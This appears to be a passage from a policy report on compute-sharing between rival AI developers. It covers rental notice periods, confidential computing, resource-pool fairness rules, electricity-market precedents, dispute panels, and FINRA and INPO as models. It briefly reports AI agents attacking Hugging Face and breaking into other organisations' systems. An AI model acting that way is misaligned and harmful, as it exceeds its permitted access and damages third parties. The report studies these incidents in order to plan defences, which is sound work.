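The most direct protection is a notice period at least as long as a move takes. Ninety days is very short by that standard. SpaceX says it brought the first part of Colossus 2 into use in 91 days, and puts the industry norm for a new 100-megawatt data centre at about two years. A tenant given 90 days' notice would have to find space in a data centre that was already finished.

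A longer notice period has a cost if it binds both sides. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, so it has to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. A staged exit might be cheaper. For example, the owner could take back a sixth of the chips each month. Musk's promised off-ramp would be worth more to Anthropic if the contract included a schedule for it.

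To limit what the owner learns, a contract can require a firewall between its hosting staff and the people who build its models, with separate records and an outside auditor. This works badly when the same person runs both sides. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and SpaceX expected him to hold about 82% of the votes after its June listing. A firewall at SpaceX is unlikely to keep information about either business from him.

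Encrypted computing, usually sold as confidential computing, protects the model itself. The chip decrypts the model's weights only inside its own protected memory, so the host's staff see scrambled data. Before sending the decryption key, the tenant checks a report of what software is running, signed with a secret built into the chip. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips can do this. It would make copying Claude much harder for a host, but the host could still measure electricity use and shut the chips down. To keep electricity use from revealing its training schedule, a tenant could run pointless work on idle chips, but that would be expensive at these rents.

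A neutral arbitrator could decide whether an owner's reason for withdrawal was genuine. Owners have a legitimate interest in a clause that lets them withdraw computing power over harm. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running in a competitor's data centre, the competitor would have had good reason to want them stopped that day. But the owner may also profit from finding harm. A contract could remove that incentive by letting the owner suspend only the harmful activity and barring it from using the freed chips for its own models for, say, six months. Arbitration does little for a renter if the owner can withdraw without giving a reason, so the notice period has to come first.

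Having several suppliers weakens any one owner's threat. In the example, a tenant with spare capacity elsewhere for half its work would lose $75 million during the gap instead of $150 million, and the most it would pay would fall to about $111 million a month. But it would have to pay for the spare capacity in the meantime.

Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on computing power from Google, $110 billion from Amazon, $31 billion from Microsoft and up to $86 billion from the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks having several suppliers gives Anthropic more room for error than smaller developers have, but warns that contracted capacity may not yet have electricity or permits. The three largest suppliers also build their own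 models, and a general shortage would affect all the suppliers at once.

### How American regulators opened the power lines

American electric utilities had a similar conflict of interest in the 1990s. A utility typically owned both power stations and the high-voltage lines in its area, so an independent generator with cheaper electricity had to ask a competitor to carry it. In April 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued two orders to address this conflict.

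Order 888 required utilities to publish terms for the use of their lines, offer those terms to everyone, and follow them for their own wholesale sales. Order 889 required them to post their spare capacity on a shared electronic system, where outsiders saw it at the same time as the utilities' own traders, and to separate the staff who ran the lines from the staff who sold power. Similar rules for data centres would make SpaceX's Grok team rent chips on the terms offered to Anthropic, and would keep it from learning about free capacity first.

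Both orders left one company in charge of both the lines and the power stations, and complaints continued. The utility calculated how much room its lines had, so a cautious estimate could shut out a competitor without an open refusal. It also decided whose deliveries to cut when a line was overloaded. Outsiders could seldom prove favouritism, but their suspicion alone discouraged trade. There was also an engineering reason to go further, because electricity spreads along every available path. One utility's sales can therefore load its neighbours' lines, and no single owner could manage that for a whole region.

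In December 1999 FERC's Order 2000 urged, but did not require, utilities to let independent regional operators run their transmission lines. Utilities that joined still owned their lines and were paid for their use, but the operators, which had no power stations of their own to favour, decided who could use them. These operators now serve roughly two-thirds of American electricity demand. Utilities in most of the South-East and much of the West still run their own lines.

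This precedent is awkward for AI companies because it ended in something close to operational control, which they are least likely to accept. It also depended on federal law, which forbids utilities regulated by FERC from discriminating unduly between customers. No American regulator has comparable authority over data centres, and the case for using it there would be weaker. Hardly anyone builds a second set of power lines beside the first, while Anthropic already rents computing power from at least half a dozen companies. If local opposition stopped new construction and left a few owners with nearly all the chips, data centres would be much more like power lines.

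Short of that, experience with electricity suggests focusing on facts outsiders can check. An owner could let an auditor compare repair times and outages on its own clusters with those on the clusters its tenants use. Those records would be harder to manipulate than an estimate of spare capacity.

### The owner's case

SpaceX built Colossus at its own risk and doesn't owe competitors access to it. Anthropic signed the agreements voluntarily, doubled some customers' usage limits as soon as it had the capacity, and can end the agreements on the same notice as SpaceX. That flexibility may also be why SpaceX rented out the machines at all. Colossus used less than half its capacity in 2025, according to International Business Times UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026), and an owner that couldn't get its chips back might prefer to leave some idle. Strict rules to protect tenants could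 therefore reduce the capacity available to rent.

SpaceX also has good reasons to keep Anthropic as a customer. In August, the same report says, Musk renamed an internal engineering chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", and a Morningstar analyst judged that renting out compute earns SpaceX far more than Grok does. In July Musk pledged never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly" (Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’* (2026)). In November he said Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts, although International Business Times UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) notes that this is not an order. SpaceX therefore looks unlikely to cut Anthropic off suddenly for now, but its interests would change if Grok caught up with Claude or if chips became much scarcer.

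The freedom to leave is a fair answer to Anthropic, which knew the terms, but a weaker one to a hospital that relies on Claude and had no part in the contract. A coordinator could treat a withdrawal like any other planned activity, which would help such customers without limiting the owner's rights. The owner would notify the coordinator on the day it told the tenant, and the coordinator would ask other owners what they could lend during the gap, which would be easier if they already contributed to a common pool. SpaceX would still get its chips back on the ninetieth day. Secrecy is less of an objection here than with release dates, because both companies now have public shareholders and would probably have to disclose the end of so large a contract.

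## Pooling computing power while each owner keeps its machines

In a pool, several owners lend one another the computing power they aren't using, and each can take its own machines back when it needs them. A borrower uses whichever owners' chips are free that week, so it doesn't depend on a single competitor the way a tenant depends on a landlord. However, it may lose the machines at short notice. Some universities and companies already run pools like this internally. Rival AI developers would find it harder because their computing jobs are larger and more secret.

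### How a pool runs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GPUnion*, describe a pool for university laboratories that own their graphics chips separately and don't want a central office to run them. It works in five steps:

1. Each laboratory installs a small control program on its machines, which tells a central scheduler which chips are free.
2. A user sends the scheduler a job, and the scheduler looks for a free machine with enough memory and a suitable chip.
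3. The system checks the job's software against a list of approved packages. The job then starts in a container, a sealed-off part of the machine from which it can't reach the owner's files.
4. The system saves the job's progress at intervals, usually on another machine.
5. The owner can stop the job at any moment with a "kill switch", without asking anybody. The scheduler then restarts the job elsewhere from the last saved copy.

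The scheduler can propose a job but can't keep it running on a machine whose owner objects, so it never has operational control. Companies would probably want each owner's program to do the checking in step 3, so that an owner could add its own reasons for refusing a job.

Li and colleagues tried the system on 11 servers for six weeks. The average share of time the chips were busy rose from 34% to 67%. However, there was no comparison group, and some of the gain came from users being able to see what was free. In a separate week-long test with 20 training jobs, 94% of jobs moved successfully when the owner gave notice. Jobs interrupted two to four times took 3–7% longer to finish.

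The video-model company Runway shares chips in a similar way between its own research teams. According to Runway's *No Idle GPUs*, a team's reserved chips go to a shared pool when idle and return when the team needs them. Runway uses the open-source scheduler Kueue, which also lets each member of a pool limit how much it borrows and lends. But Runway's teams have the same boss, who can settle disputes over who needs the chips more.

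### Dividing the spare capacity

Suppose owners A, B and C contribute 50, 30 and 20 units of computing power, where a unit might be a thousand chips. This week A wants 30, B wants 45 and C wants 40, which makes 115 units of demand for 100 units of supply. The scheduler divides them as follows:

1. Each owner gets what it wants, up to what it contributed. That gives A 30, B 30 and C 20.
2. A's other 20 units are spare. B still wants 15 and C still wants 20, so each gets 10.
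3. If B had wanted only 4 more, it would have received 4 and C the remaining 16.

| Owner | Contributes | Wants | Up to its own contribution | With a share of the spare | After A recalls all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 45 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

Without the pool, 80 units would be busy and A's other 20 would be idle. The pool puts all 100 to work.

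The spare capacity in step 2 doesn't have to be split equally. Red Hat's *Configuring fair sharing* describes software that can divide unused capacity either equally or by weight. If the weights followed contributions, B would end with 42 units and C with 28. Equal splits favour small owners, but they also let an owner gain by registering as two. If C registered two subsidiaries with 10 units each, the scheduler would split the spare 20 units three ways, and C would get about 13 instead of 10. *Variable population manipulations of reallocation rules in economies with single-peaked preferences* (2022) notes that sharing in proportion to contributions resists this manipulation. Companies with subsidiaries in several countries should therefore probably use weights based on contributions.

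### When an owner takes its machines back

Now suppose A wants all 50 units. B and C lose 10 units each and return to what they contributed. Each still has as much capacity as it would have had outside the pool, but both may lose work.

How much borrowers lose depends on where they put their jobs. If B spreads a single training run across its own 30 units and 10 of A's, losing A's units stops the whole run, and B has to restart it on its own 30. If B puts a separate, smaller job on A's machines, only that job stops. Borrowers should keep jobs that must not be interrupted on their own machines.

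When a recall comes without notice, the borrower loses everything since the last save. Saving more often reduces that loss but takes time from the work. *ReclaimNet* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard formula for balancing the two. The best interval between saves is the square root of (2 × the time a save takes × the average time between unannounced recalls). If a save takes six minutes (0.1 hours) and recalls come every 20 hours, the borrower should save every √(2 × 0.1 × 20) = 2 hours, and loses an hour's work per recall on average. If recalls come every five hours, it should save hourly.

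The borrower need not lose anything if the notice is long enough to copy the job's progress to another machine and restart it there. In Jia and colleagues' pool of 54 machines in four university buildings, the largest saved jobs were 48 gigabytes. Copying one took more than six minutes over a one-gigabit link, and would have taken about 27 minutes at the speed they measured between buildings at busy times. The saved state of a very large model might be 10 terabytes, which would take 13 minutes to copy at 100 gigabits a second but 22 hours at one gigabit a second.

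Owners gave no notice in 42% of the departures in that pool. They also tended to reclaim their machines around lunch and in the early evening, when the campus network was slowest. By adjusting how often jobs saved their progress and where they moved, the system lost 66% less work than an ordinary scheduler that stops a job and puts it back in the queue. Companies could improve on this with contracts that, for instance, require a day's notice for commercial recalls and allow instant recalls only for security.

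### Sharing several resources at once

Jobs need chips, memory and network capacity in different proportions, so members may be short of different resources. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a rule for dividing a pool in this case. A member's dominant resource is the one for which it uses the largest fraction of the pool's total. The rule gives every member the same fraction of its dominant resource and makes that fraction as large as possible.

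In *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015) work through an example from Ghodsi and colleagues of a pool with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of member X's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of member Y's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte.

1. One of X's tasks uses 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so X's dominant resource is memory. One of Y's uses 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so Y's is processors.
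2. The fractions are equal when 2/9 times X's tasks equals 1/3 times Y's tasks. X therefore runs three tasks for every two of Y's.
3. Three of X's tasks and two of Y's use all 9 processors and 14 gigabytes. The processors have run out, so the scheduler stops there.

X gets 12 gigabytes, two-thirds of the memory, and Y gets 6 processors, two-thirds of the total. Both run more tasks this way than if each had taken half of everything, when X would have run 2.25 tasks and Y 1.5.

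Parkes and colleagues extend the rule to members with unequal contributions by weighting each member's fraction by what it put in. They prove that under the extended rule, every member does at least as well as it would with its own contribution, and no member gains by misstating what its jobs need. They also prove that no member would prefer another's allocation after allowing for the difference in their contributions, and that no member could do more work without another doing less.

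With these guarantees, a pool of three resources may do only about a third of the total work it could, because the rule is based on each member's share rather than the sum. Parkes and colleagues show that every rule with any one of the first three guarantees has the same weakness.

The proofs also assume that the scheduler can split jobs into pieces of any size, but a training run that needs 4,000 chips cannot run on 2,000. For jobs of fixed size, Parkes and colleagues prove that no rule can at once ensure honest reporting, avoid waste and leave no owner worse off for joining. Metin (2025), in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness*, argues that the original method can give extra resources to users who inflate their demands.

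Adding capacity to the pool can even hurt a member. If somebody donated another 18 gigabytes to X and Y's pool, each of X's tasks would use a smaller fraction of the memory, so X would be entitled to run more of them. X and Y would then get 4.5 processors each, and Y would drop from 2 tasks to 1.5. According to Ghodsi and colleagues' slides, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, no rule can prevent this while also wasting nothing and guaranteeing everyone a fair minimum. A member might therefore object to a newcomer even if it brings plenty of capacity.

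### What survives false reports and departures

The honesty guarantee covers only what members say they need. Parkes and colleagues assume that everyone knows what each member contributed. That is reasonable for a cloud company's customers but not for rivals with private data centres, who may misstate their capacity or leave and take their machines with them.

| Guarantee | If an owner misstates its capacity | If an owner leaves with its machines |
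|---|---|---|
| No member does worse than alone | Holds if every owner can recall its machines | Holds for the others, apart from interrupted work |
| No member gains by lying about its needs | Holds, but lying about capacity may pay | Holds for the others, but leaving to trade privately may pay |
| No member prefers another's allocation | Fails, because the weights are wrong | Holds once the scheduler recalculates |
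| Nothing goes to waste | Holds only for machines on the list | Holds only for the machines that remain |

The kill switch protects the most important guarantee, which is that an owner that recalls its machines has what it would have had alone, however badly the others behave.

An owner can gain by overstating its capacity under the simple rule. If C lists 40 units but owns only 20, the scheduler's first step gives C all 40 units it wants. Nothing is left to share, and B drops from 40 to 30. *Let's Share* (2020) suggests a remedy. In its model, each owner serves its own jobs first and shares only what remains, and no member gains by misreporting its capacity. If C had to fill the 40 units it listed with its own jobs before using anyone else's machines, it would be clear at once that 20 were missing.

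Understating capacity is harder to prevent. A gets its 30 units whether or not it lists the spare 20, so it gains nothing by lending them, and even a small worry about secrecy could lead it to keep them. Kidney exchanges have had this problem. Hospitals pool patients who have a willing but incompatible donor, so that two pairs can swap kidneys, but each hospital is tempted to match its easy cases itself. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) describes simulations, based on data from three of the largest American programmes, in which withholding the easy pairs made the whole pool inefficient. Preventing this may mean giving up many transplants. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024) cites a proof by Ashlagi and Roth that a rule can't guarantee more than half the possible transplants if it gives hospitals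 no reason to hide pairs and leaves no hospital worse off. Members of a compute pool might similarly lend their oldest chips and keep the newest.

An owner could also leave the pool to make a private deal. If A left and lent its spare 20 units directly to C, C would have 40 units instead of 30 and could pay A for the loan. B would be left with its own 30.

Repayment would give owners a reason to lend. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) describes a pool of three members that each contribute one unit per round for three rounds. Two want two units every round. The third wants nothing until the last round, when it wants six. A rule that divides each round's units separately gives the first two members four units each in total and the third only one, although all three wanted the same total and the third had lent its unit twice. The paper's rule, LendRecoup, records each loan as a credit,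 so the third member gets all three units in the last round and everyone ends with three.

In simulations with 50 members and 500 rounds, using Google's records of demand on one of its clusters, no member did worse under LendRecoup than it would have alone. Two other rules that try to even out totals over time left about 36% of members worse off.

Credits again give members a reason to lie. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can repay lenders, waste nothing and make honesty each member's best strategy while treating all members alike. In one of their examples, a member gains half a unit by pretending to need nothing in the first round, which earns it credit to spend later. The gain from lying may be limited, however. Fikioris and Agarwal (2021), in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands*, studied another rule that evens out members' totals over time. They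 proved that with a single resource, a liar can get at most one and a half times what it would get honestly.

Departures are a worse problem for credits. LendRecoup assumes that the members and their contributions never change, but a developer that has borrowed heavily could leave in debt. Requiring a deposit or settling balances in cash every month would deal with this, though monthly payments would make the pool more like a rental market.

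### How electric utilities pool power

Electric utilities first pooled power to cover emergencies. Suppose five utilities each have one large plant that produces 1,000 megawatts. Alone, each has to keep 1,000 megawatts in reserve in case its plant fails. If two plants hardly ever fail at once, the five can share a single reserve of 1,000 megawatts and keep 200 each. When a plant fails, its owner draws on the others briefly, often for about an hour, while it finds replacement power. The loose power pools of the twentieth century did little more than this. Their members also coordinated repairs and sold one another surplus power, but each decided which of its own plants ran. Tight pools, such as the one in the mid-Atlantic states that became the operator PJM, decided centrally which plants ran.

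The Western Energy Imbalance Market falls between the two. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, launched it in November 2014 for utilities across the American West. Each member has to show before the hour starts that it can supply its own customers, so it can't count on the others to do so. Plant owners then offer to raise or lower their output at a stated price. Every 15 minutes, and again every 5, CAISO's software finds the cheapest mix of offers that the lines can carry. Members keep their plants and run their own lines, whereas a regional operator would direct the transmission system for all of them. An owner can decline to offer a plant, but once the market accepts an offer, the owner has to follow the instruction.

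The market saved its members $12 million in the third quarter of 2015, according to CAISO's *Western Energy Imbalance Market Q3 benefits total $12m*. In the second quarter of 2026 it saved them $459.71 million (CAISO's *Western Energy Markets benefits report* (2026)), and the total since launch reached $9.08 billion (CAISO's *Western Energy Markets Quarterly Benefits Report debuts with first Extended Day-Ahead Market*). The market's 24 members now serve nearly 80% of the West's electricity demand. One of them, Portland General Electric, puts its gain since 2017 at about $377 million, according to T&D World's *PGE Begins Operations in CAISO Extended Day-Ahead Market*.

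These savings are CAISO's own estimates, based on modeling what members would have spent without its market. CAISO changed its method in the report for late 2025, according to RTO Insider's *CAISO WEIM Surpasses $8B in Cumulative Benefits* (2026), so earlier and later figures aren't strictly comparable. Even if the estimates are far too high, the market's growth would be hard to explain if members didn't find it worthwhile, since each chose to join.

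After seeing these savings, some utilities went further. On 1 May 2026 CAISO opened a day-ahead market, which lets members decide 24 hours in advance which plants to start (pv magazine USA's *Western grid enters new era as CAISO launches Extended Day-Ahead Market* (2026)). It saved $11.38 million in its first two months. But a rival operator, the Southwest Power Pool, is setting up its own version, and power doesn't flow as efficiently across the border between two markets. *Market boundaries matter* (Bueno and Gomanie, 2026) reports a model of the year 2032 in which good coordination across that border saves up to $840 million a year compared with poor coordination. Two environmental groups, which employ Bueno and Gomanie, commissioned the model. Compute owners that formed two rival pools would have the same problem and need common job formats to move work between them.

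Electricity is in some ways easier to share than compute. A megawatt from one plant can replace a megawatt from another, and a utility that loses a purchase has no half-finished work to save, as a developer may when it loses borrowed chips. Utilities also gain from trading because their supplies differ, with spare solar power in California at midday and flexible dams in the Northwest. AI developers' customers work somewhat different hours, but the developers tend to be short of chips at the same time, and a pool has nothing to share when all its members need more.

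### Public computing networks

Governments pool computing power too, mainly for researchers and smaller companies. How much an owner can refuse varies:

| Scheme | Who owns the machines | Who chooses the jobs | What an owner can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Public agencies, universities and companies that donate time | Reviewers, through the National Science Foundation | Anything beyond what it agreed to donate |
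| EuroHPC's AI factories | The EU's supercomputing body and host countries | The EU body for its share of time, the host country for the rest | Jobs in its own share of time |
| China's national computing network | Telecom companies, local governments and private firms | Customers, with the state guiding where capacity goes | Ordinary customers, but probably not the state |

The National Science Foundation launched the American scheme as a pilot in January 2024. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to contribute, and in 2025 the foundation invited proposals to run a permanent operations centre. Each contributor decides in advance how much to give, and others choose which projects receive it. No company would give away capacity that it needed for its own models.

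By October 2025, EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, had chosen 19 AI factories, which are supercomputers with support staff, meant largely for start-ups and researchers. The EU and the host country each get machine time in line with what they paid. Rival companies that built a testing cluster together could also divide its time in advance, which avoids most arguments about individual jobs.

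China's government approved eight national computing hubs in 2022, partly to move work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheaper power. In 2025 the industry ministry set a target of linking public computing centres across the country under common standards by 2028. The owners keep their centres and sell capacity, so they can presumably turn some customers away. But a state-owned telecom company would find it much harder to refuse a job the government wanted done.

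### What rivals could put in a pool

Rivals' chips differ more than a university's. A job written for Google, Amazon or Nvidia chips won't run on the others until engineers adapt it. *Dominant Resource Fairness with Meta-Types* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends dominant resource fairness to this case. Each member states which types of chip it can use, and the scheduler steers flexible members towards the types that less flexible members can't use. The four guarantees still hold, but an owner is sure not to lose by joining only if its weight reflects the capacity it contributed and could have used itself. The pool would be most useful to developers that can run their jobs on several types of chip.

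Network speed limits how finely a scheduler can divide a job. In Jia and colleagues' pool, connections within a building were about 3.4 times as fast as those between buildings. Slower connections between two companies' data centres would matter far more to a large training run, because its chips constantly exchange results and the slowest link delays them all. A pool should therefore lend whole blocks of connected chips, even though this leaves some idle.

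Borrowing also puts the secrecy of a model's weights at risk, because the borrower has to load them onto a competitor's machines. Encrypted computing reduces the risk, but every additional site is another place from which someone could steal the model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The schedule of spare capacity is also sensitive, and only the scheduler should see all of it, partly because competition law limits what rivals may tell each other about capacity.

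Ordinary training is a poor fit on all these counts. It needs thousands of identical chips for weeks, puts a company's most valuable secret on a rival's machines, and helps the borrower compete with the lender. A developer that wants more training capacity can rent it, and an owner would rather have the rent than a credit. Belfield instead considers a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs at heavily secured sites. That would protect the weights better than a pool, but companies would no longer decide what to train there.

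Joint safety tests suit a pool much better. A test usually consists of thousands of short, independent tasks, so a recall loses minutes of work rather than days. The model's weights can also stay on its developer's machines. If B needs ten more units to test a new model, it can run the tests on its own machines and move ten units of less secret work, such as processing public data, to A's. Similarly, to test how two companies' agents behave together, each company could host its own model while the agents interact on a copy of a website that runs on pooled machines, so neither company would have to trust the other's test site.

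Emergency defence work is the closest match to the utilities' shared reserve. Each company might promise 2% of its chips for up to three days when a serious flaw becomes public, so that maintainers can search for related flaws and test repairs. The companies could host open models, whose weights are public, or run their own models for the maintainers and share the outputs instead of giving them access to the chips. Hugging Face used open models in responding to its own intrusion in July, which suggests they are already good enough for some of this work.

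The utilities' arithmetic assumes that two plants rarely fail together, but a flaw in widely used software can hit every data centre in the same hour. Each company would then want its reserve for its own repairs. The promise would be more reliable if the companies set the reserve machines aside in advance for outside defenders and didn't count on using them themselves.

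## Settling disputes, and the bodies that could do it

Most arrangements between rivals produce disputes. A company might hold back machines in an emergency after promising them to a shared reserve, and its partners would question whether it had a good reason. The companies may also disagree about whether a changed launch date counts as a new filing, whether an exception applies, or whether an owner gave proper notice. They have no common superior to decide for them, so their charter has to specify who will hear a dispute, how long they have, and what happens if nobody agrees.

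### Four steps with deadlines

Suppose the coordinator tells developers A and B that both have filed for the second week of March, and B filed first. The charter could take them through four steps:

1. The technical contacts named in the filings have two days to check that the clash is real. They can settle anything that leaves the launch dates alone, such as sending their bug reports to different maintainers first.
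2. If a date has to move, one executive from each company has three days to negotiate, with the coordinator present. Each executive needs the authority to accept a new date on the spot.
3. A neutral panel then has five days. Its three members have no stake in either company. They read a short statement from each side, hear from the maintainers who would bear the load, and choose.
4. The loser can go to a regulator or a court, which works to its own timetable.

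| Step | Time | What the companies may do meanwhile | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical contacts | 2 days | Prepare their releases, but not announce a date in the disputed week | The dispute goes to the executives |
| Executives | 3 days | The same | The dispute goes to the panel |
| Panel | 5 days | B may announce its date, because it filed first; A may not | B keeps the week |
| Regulator or court | Weeks to years | Follow the panel's decision | The panel's decision stands |

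The panel takes up to ten days to decide. If the coordinator flags the clash more than ten days before the contested week, the ban on releasing doesn't delay B, because the dispute ends before the week begins. If A files late, B should go ahead. Otherwise any company could delay a competitor by filing for the same week at the last minute and starting a dispute.

Agents need much shorter deadlines, perhaps an hour for the duty officers, four hours for executives and a day for the panel. Until the dispute is settled, both companies' agents could read the disputed website but not change it. This restriction could also be the default outcome, since it does little harm to the website and gives both companies a reason to settle. For rented chips, the default should follow the contract. The owner takes its machines back on the agreed date, and the panel decides only whether the owner owes the tenant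 money.

A panel with five days can't design its own schedule. It could borrow final-offer arbitration, which American baseball has used for salary disputes since 1974. Each side submits one complete proposal, and the panel has to pick one of them rather than a compromise. A company that asks for too much is likely to lose to a more reasonable rival, so both have a reason to be moderate. Both proposals could still be bad for the maintainers, so the panel should be able to reject both and apply the default.

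Courts are slow, but they can enforce the panel's decision. If the charter treats the decision as an arbitration award, more than 170 countries, including China and the United States, have promised under the New York Convention of 1958 to enforce it, which is more countries than any national regulator can reach. Judges are more comfortable ordering a company to pay money than ordering it not to publish a model, so the charter should also set in advance the sum a company owes for breaking a release window.

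### What the default is worth

Suppose a week's delay would cost A $10 million and B $4 million. Under the default in the table, B keeps the week, so A loses $10 million and B loses nothing. If payment is allowed, A can pay B to move, and any price between $4 million and $10 million leaves both better off. At $7 million, each is $3 million better off than under the default, and their combined loss is only the $4 million cost of B's delay. If the charter bars payment, B has no reason to move, and together they lose $6 million more than necessary.

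If both releases go ahead unless the companies agree otherwise, the outcome depends on what a collision costs. Suppose a collision costs each company $3 million and outside defenders $20 million. B loses $3 million by colliding and $4 million by moving, so it will move for anything over $1 million, and A will pay up to $3 million to avoid the collision. Without payment neither company moves, and the defenders have to cope with both releases.

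The charter could also make both companies wait until they agree. B would then lose its $4 million whether it refused or let A have the week, so A could buy the week for almost any sum up to $10 million. B would probably demand close to $10 million, because waiting hurts A more. Without payment, each company may refuse to give up the week in the hope that the other will.

| Default outcome | What A pays B for the week | Companies' loss with payment | Companies' loss without payment | Defenders' loss without payment |
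|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, the first to file, keeps the week | $4–10 million | $4 million | $10 million | None |
| Both release | $1–3 million | $4 million | $6 million | $20 million |
| Neither releases | Up to $10 million | $4 million | $14 million | None |

If payment is possible, A gets the week under every default, and the default affects only how much B receives. The economist Ronald Coase made this argument famous in 1960. If payment isn't possible, the default determines who releases when. Two companies writing the charter alone would then be tempted to choose "both release", which costs them the least. But it is the worst choice once the defenders' $20 million is included, so the people who handle the bug reports should have a say in the charter.

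Payment doesn't always protect the defenders either. If a collision cost each company only $1.5 million, the pair would lose $3 million by colliding and $4 million if B moved. No payment would suit both, so they would collide and the defenders would still lose $20 million. Giving the week to the first company to file avoids this, which is a good reason to choose that rule.

Real negotiators also hide their costs. A might claim that a week is worth only $5 million to it, while B holds out for $8 million until time runs out. Economists proved in the 1980s that when each side knows only its own costs, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Payment also favours rich developers, and competition law may rule out cash. A could instead offer B its next testing slot or the first choice of windows next quarter, much as airlines swap landing slots.

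### Why a company would obey

Suppose the panel gives B the week and payment isn't allowed. A loses $10 million if it waits but only $3 million if it ignores the panel and collides with B, so breaking the rule saves it $7 million. Because the coordinator can't stop A's model, it needs some other way to impose a loss of more than $7 million on A for breaking the rule.

If the coordinator expelled A, A would lose its place in the testing queue, the warnings about rivals' plans and its share of any pool. These benefits might be worth far more than $7 million to a company about to test its next model, but almost nothing to one that has just finished testing.

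Publicity costs little money and works best on companies with cautious customers such as banks and hospitals. But it loses its effect over time. In a year when several developers admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, few newspapers would cover a launch that came a week early.

An insurer could discourage developers from breaking agreed windows by raising their premiums when they do. If A paid $40 million a year for cover and its premium rose by a fifth after it broke a window, the extra $8 million would be slightly more than it had gained by doing so. However, the insurer would have to believe that companies that break windows make more claims, and the largest developers can cover many of their own losses without insurance.

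Customers could use their contracts to require suppliers to follow the panel's decisions. A government department could demand this of all its suppliers without a new law. Customers' interests are mixed, though, because most of A's customers would like its new model sooner.

The law has the most force. In the summer of 2026, Washington showed that it could switch off the most powerful models overnight when it shut down Fable 5, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. But no American law requires a developer to obey a coordinator. Tam, in *United States*, describes state laws on safety plans, incident reports and audits, and notes that federal bills requiring tests before release have yet to pass. A legislature could require every large developer to belong to a recognised coordinator, as American law requires stockbrokers to belong to a recognised body, without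 setting release dates itself.

### FINRA and compulsory membership

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American stockbroking firms, which fund it through fees. By law, a firm that trades securities with the public has to join, and it has no other body to join, so a firm that FINRA expels has to leave the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government regulator, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

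FINRA's disputes go through steps much like those above. Its staff bring a case before a hearing panel, which usually includes two people from the industry. The loser can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. A firm that appeals to the SEC normally doesn't have to pay its fine until the SEC rules, but an expulsion takes effect during the appeal.

Alpine Securities, a broker that FINRA tried to expel through a fast-track procedure, challenged that last point. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm this way before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body can't use so much government power unsupervised. An AI body with compulsory membership would probably face the same limit. It could penalise a developer quickly, but a government agency would have to review its harshest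 decisions before they took effect.

FINRA's penalties can be severe. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million, partly for failures that locked them out of their accounts during the market turmoil of March 2020. In a typical year, FINRA bars well over a hundred people from the securities industry.

It has also missed enormous frauds. Bernard Madoff's firm had been a member for decades when his Ponzi scheme, the largest on record, collapsed in December 2008. Two months later the SEC accused Allen Stanford of a fraud of about $7 billion. FINRA's own review found that its predecessor had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The frauds were missed partly because staff doubted whether the bank deposits Stanford sold were securities, and because Madoff ran his scheme through an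 advisory business that FINRA didn't supervise. An AI body that covered only public releases could similarly miss a dangerous model that a company used internally.

### INPO and the pressure of peers

The nuclear industry got similar discipline from a body that no law required companies to join. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and electric utilities feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

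About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other plants inspects each plant and grades it from 1 to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but presents them at an annual meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant hears the result in front of the other executives. The industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

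In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times a year. By the late 1990s, that had fallen to less than once a year. Over the same period, the reactors' average output rose from under 60% of capacity to nearly 90%. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its supervision after the accident.

INPO often needed that regulator's help. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and the two top executives soon left. Neither body noticed a more serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football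 almost all the way through the reactor's lid.

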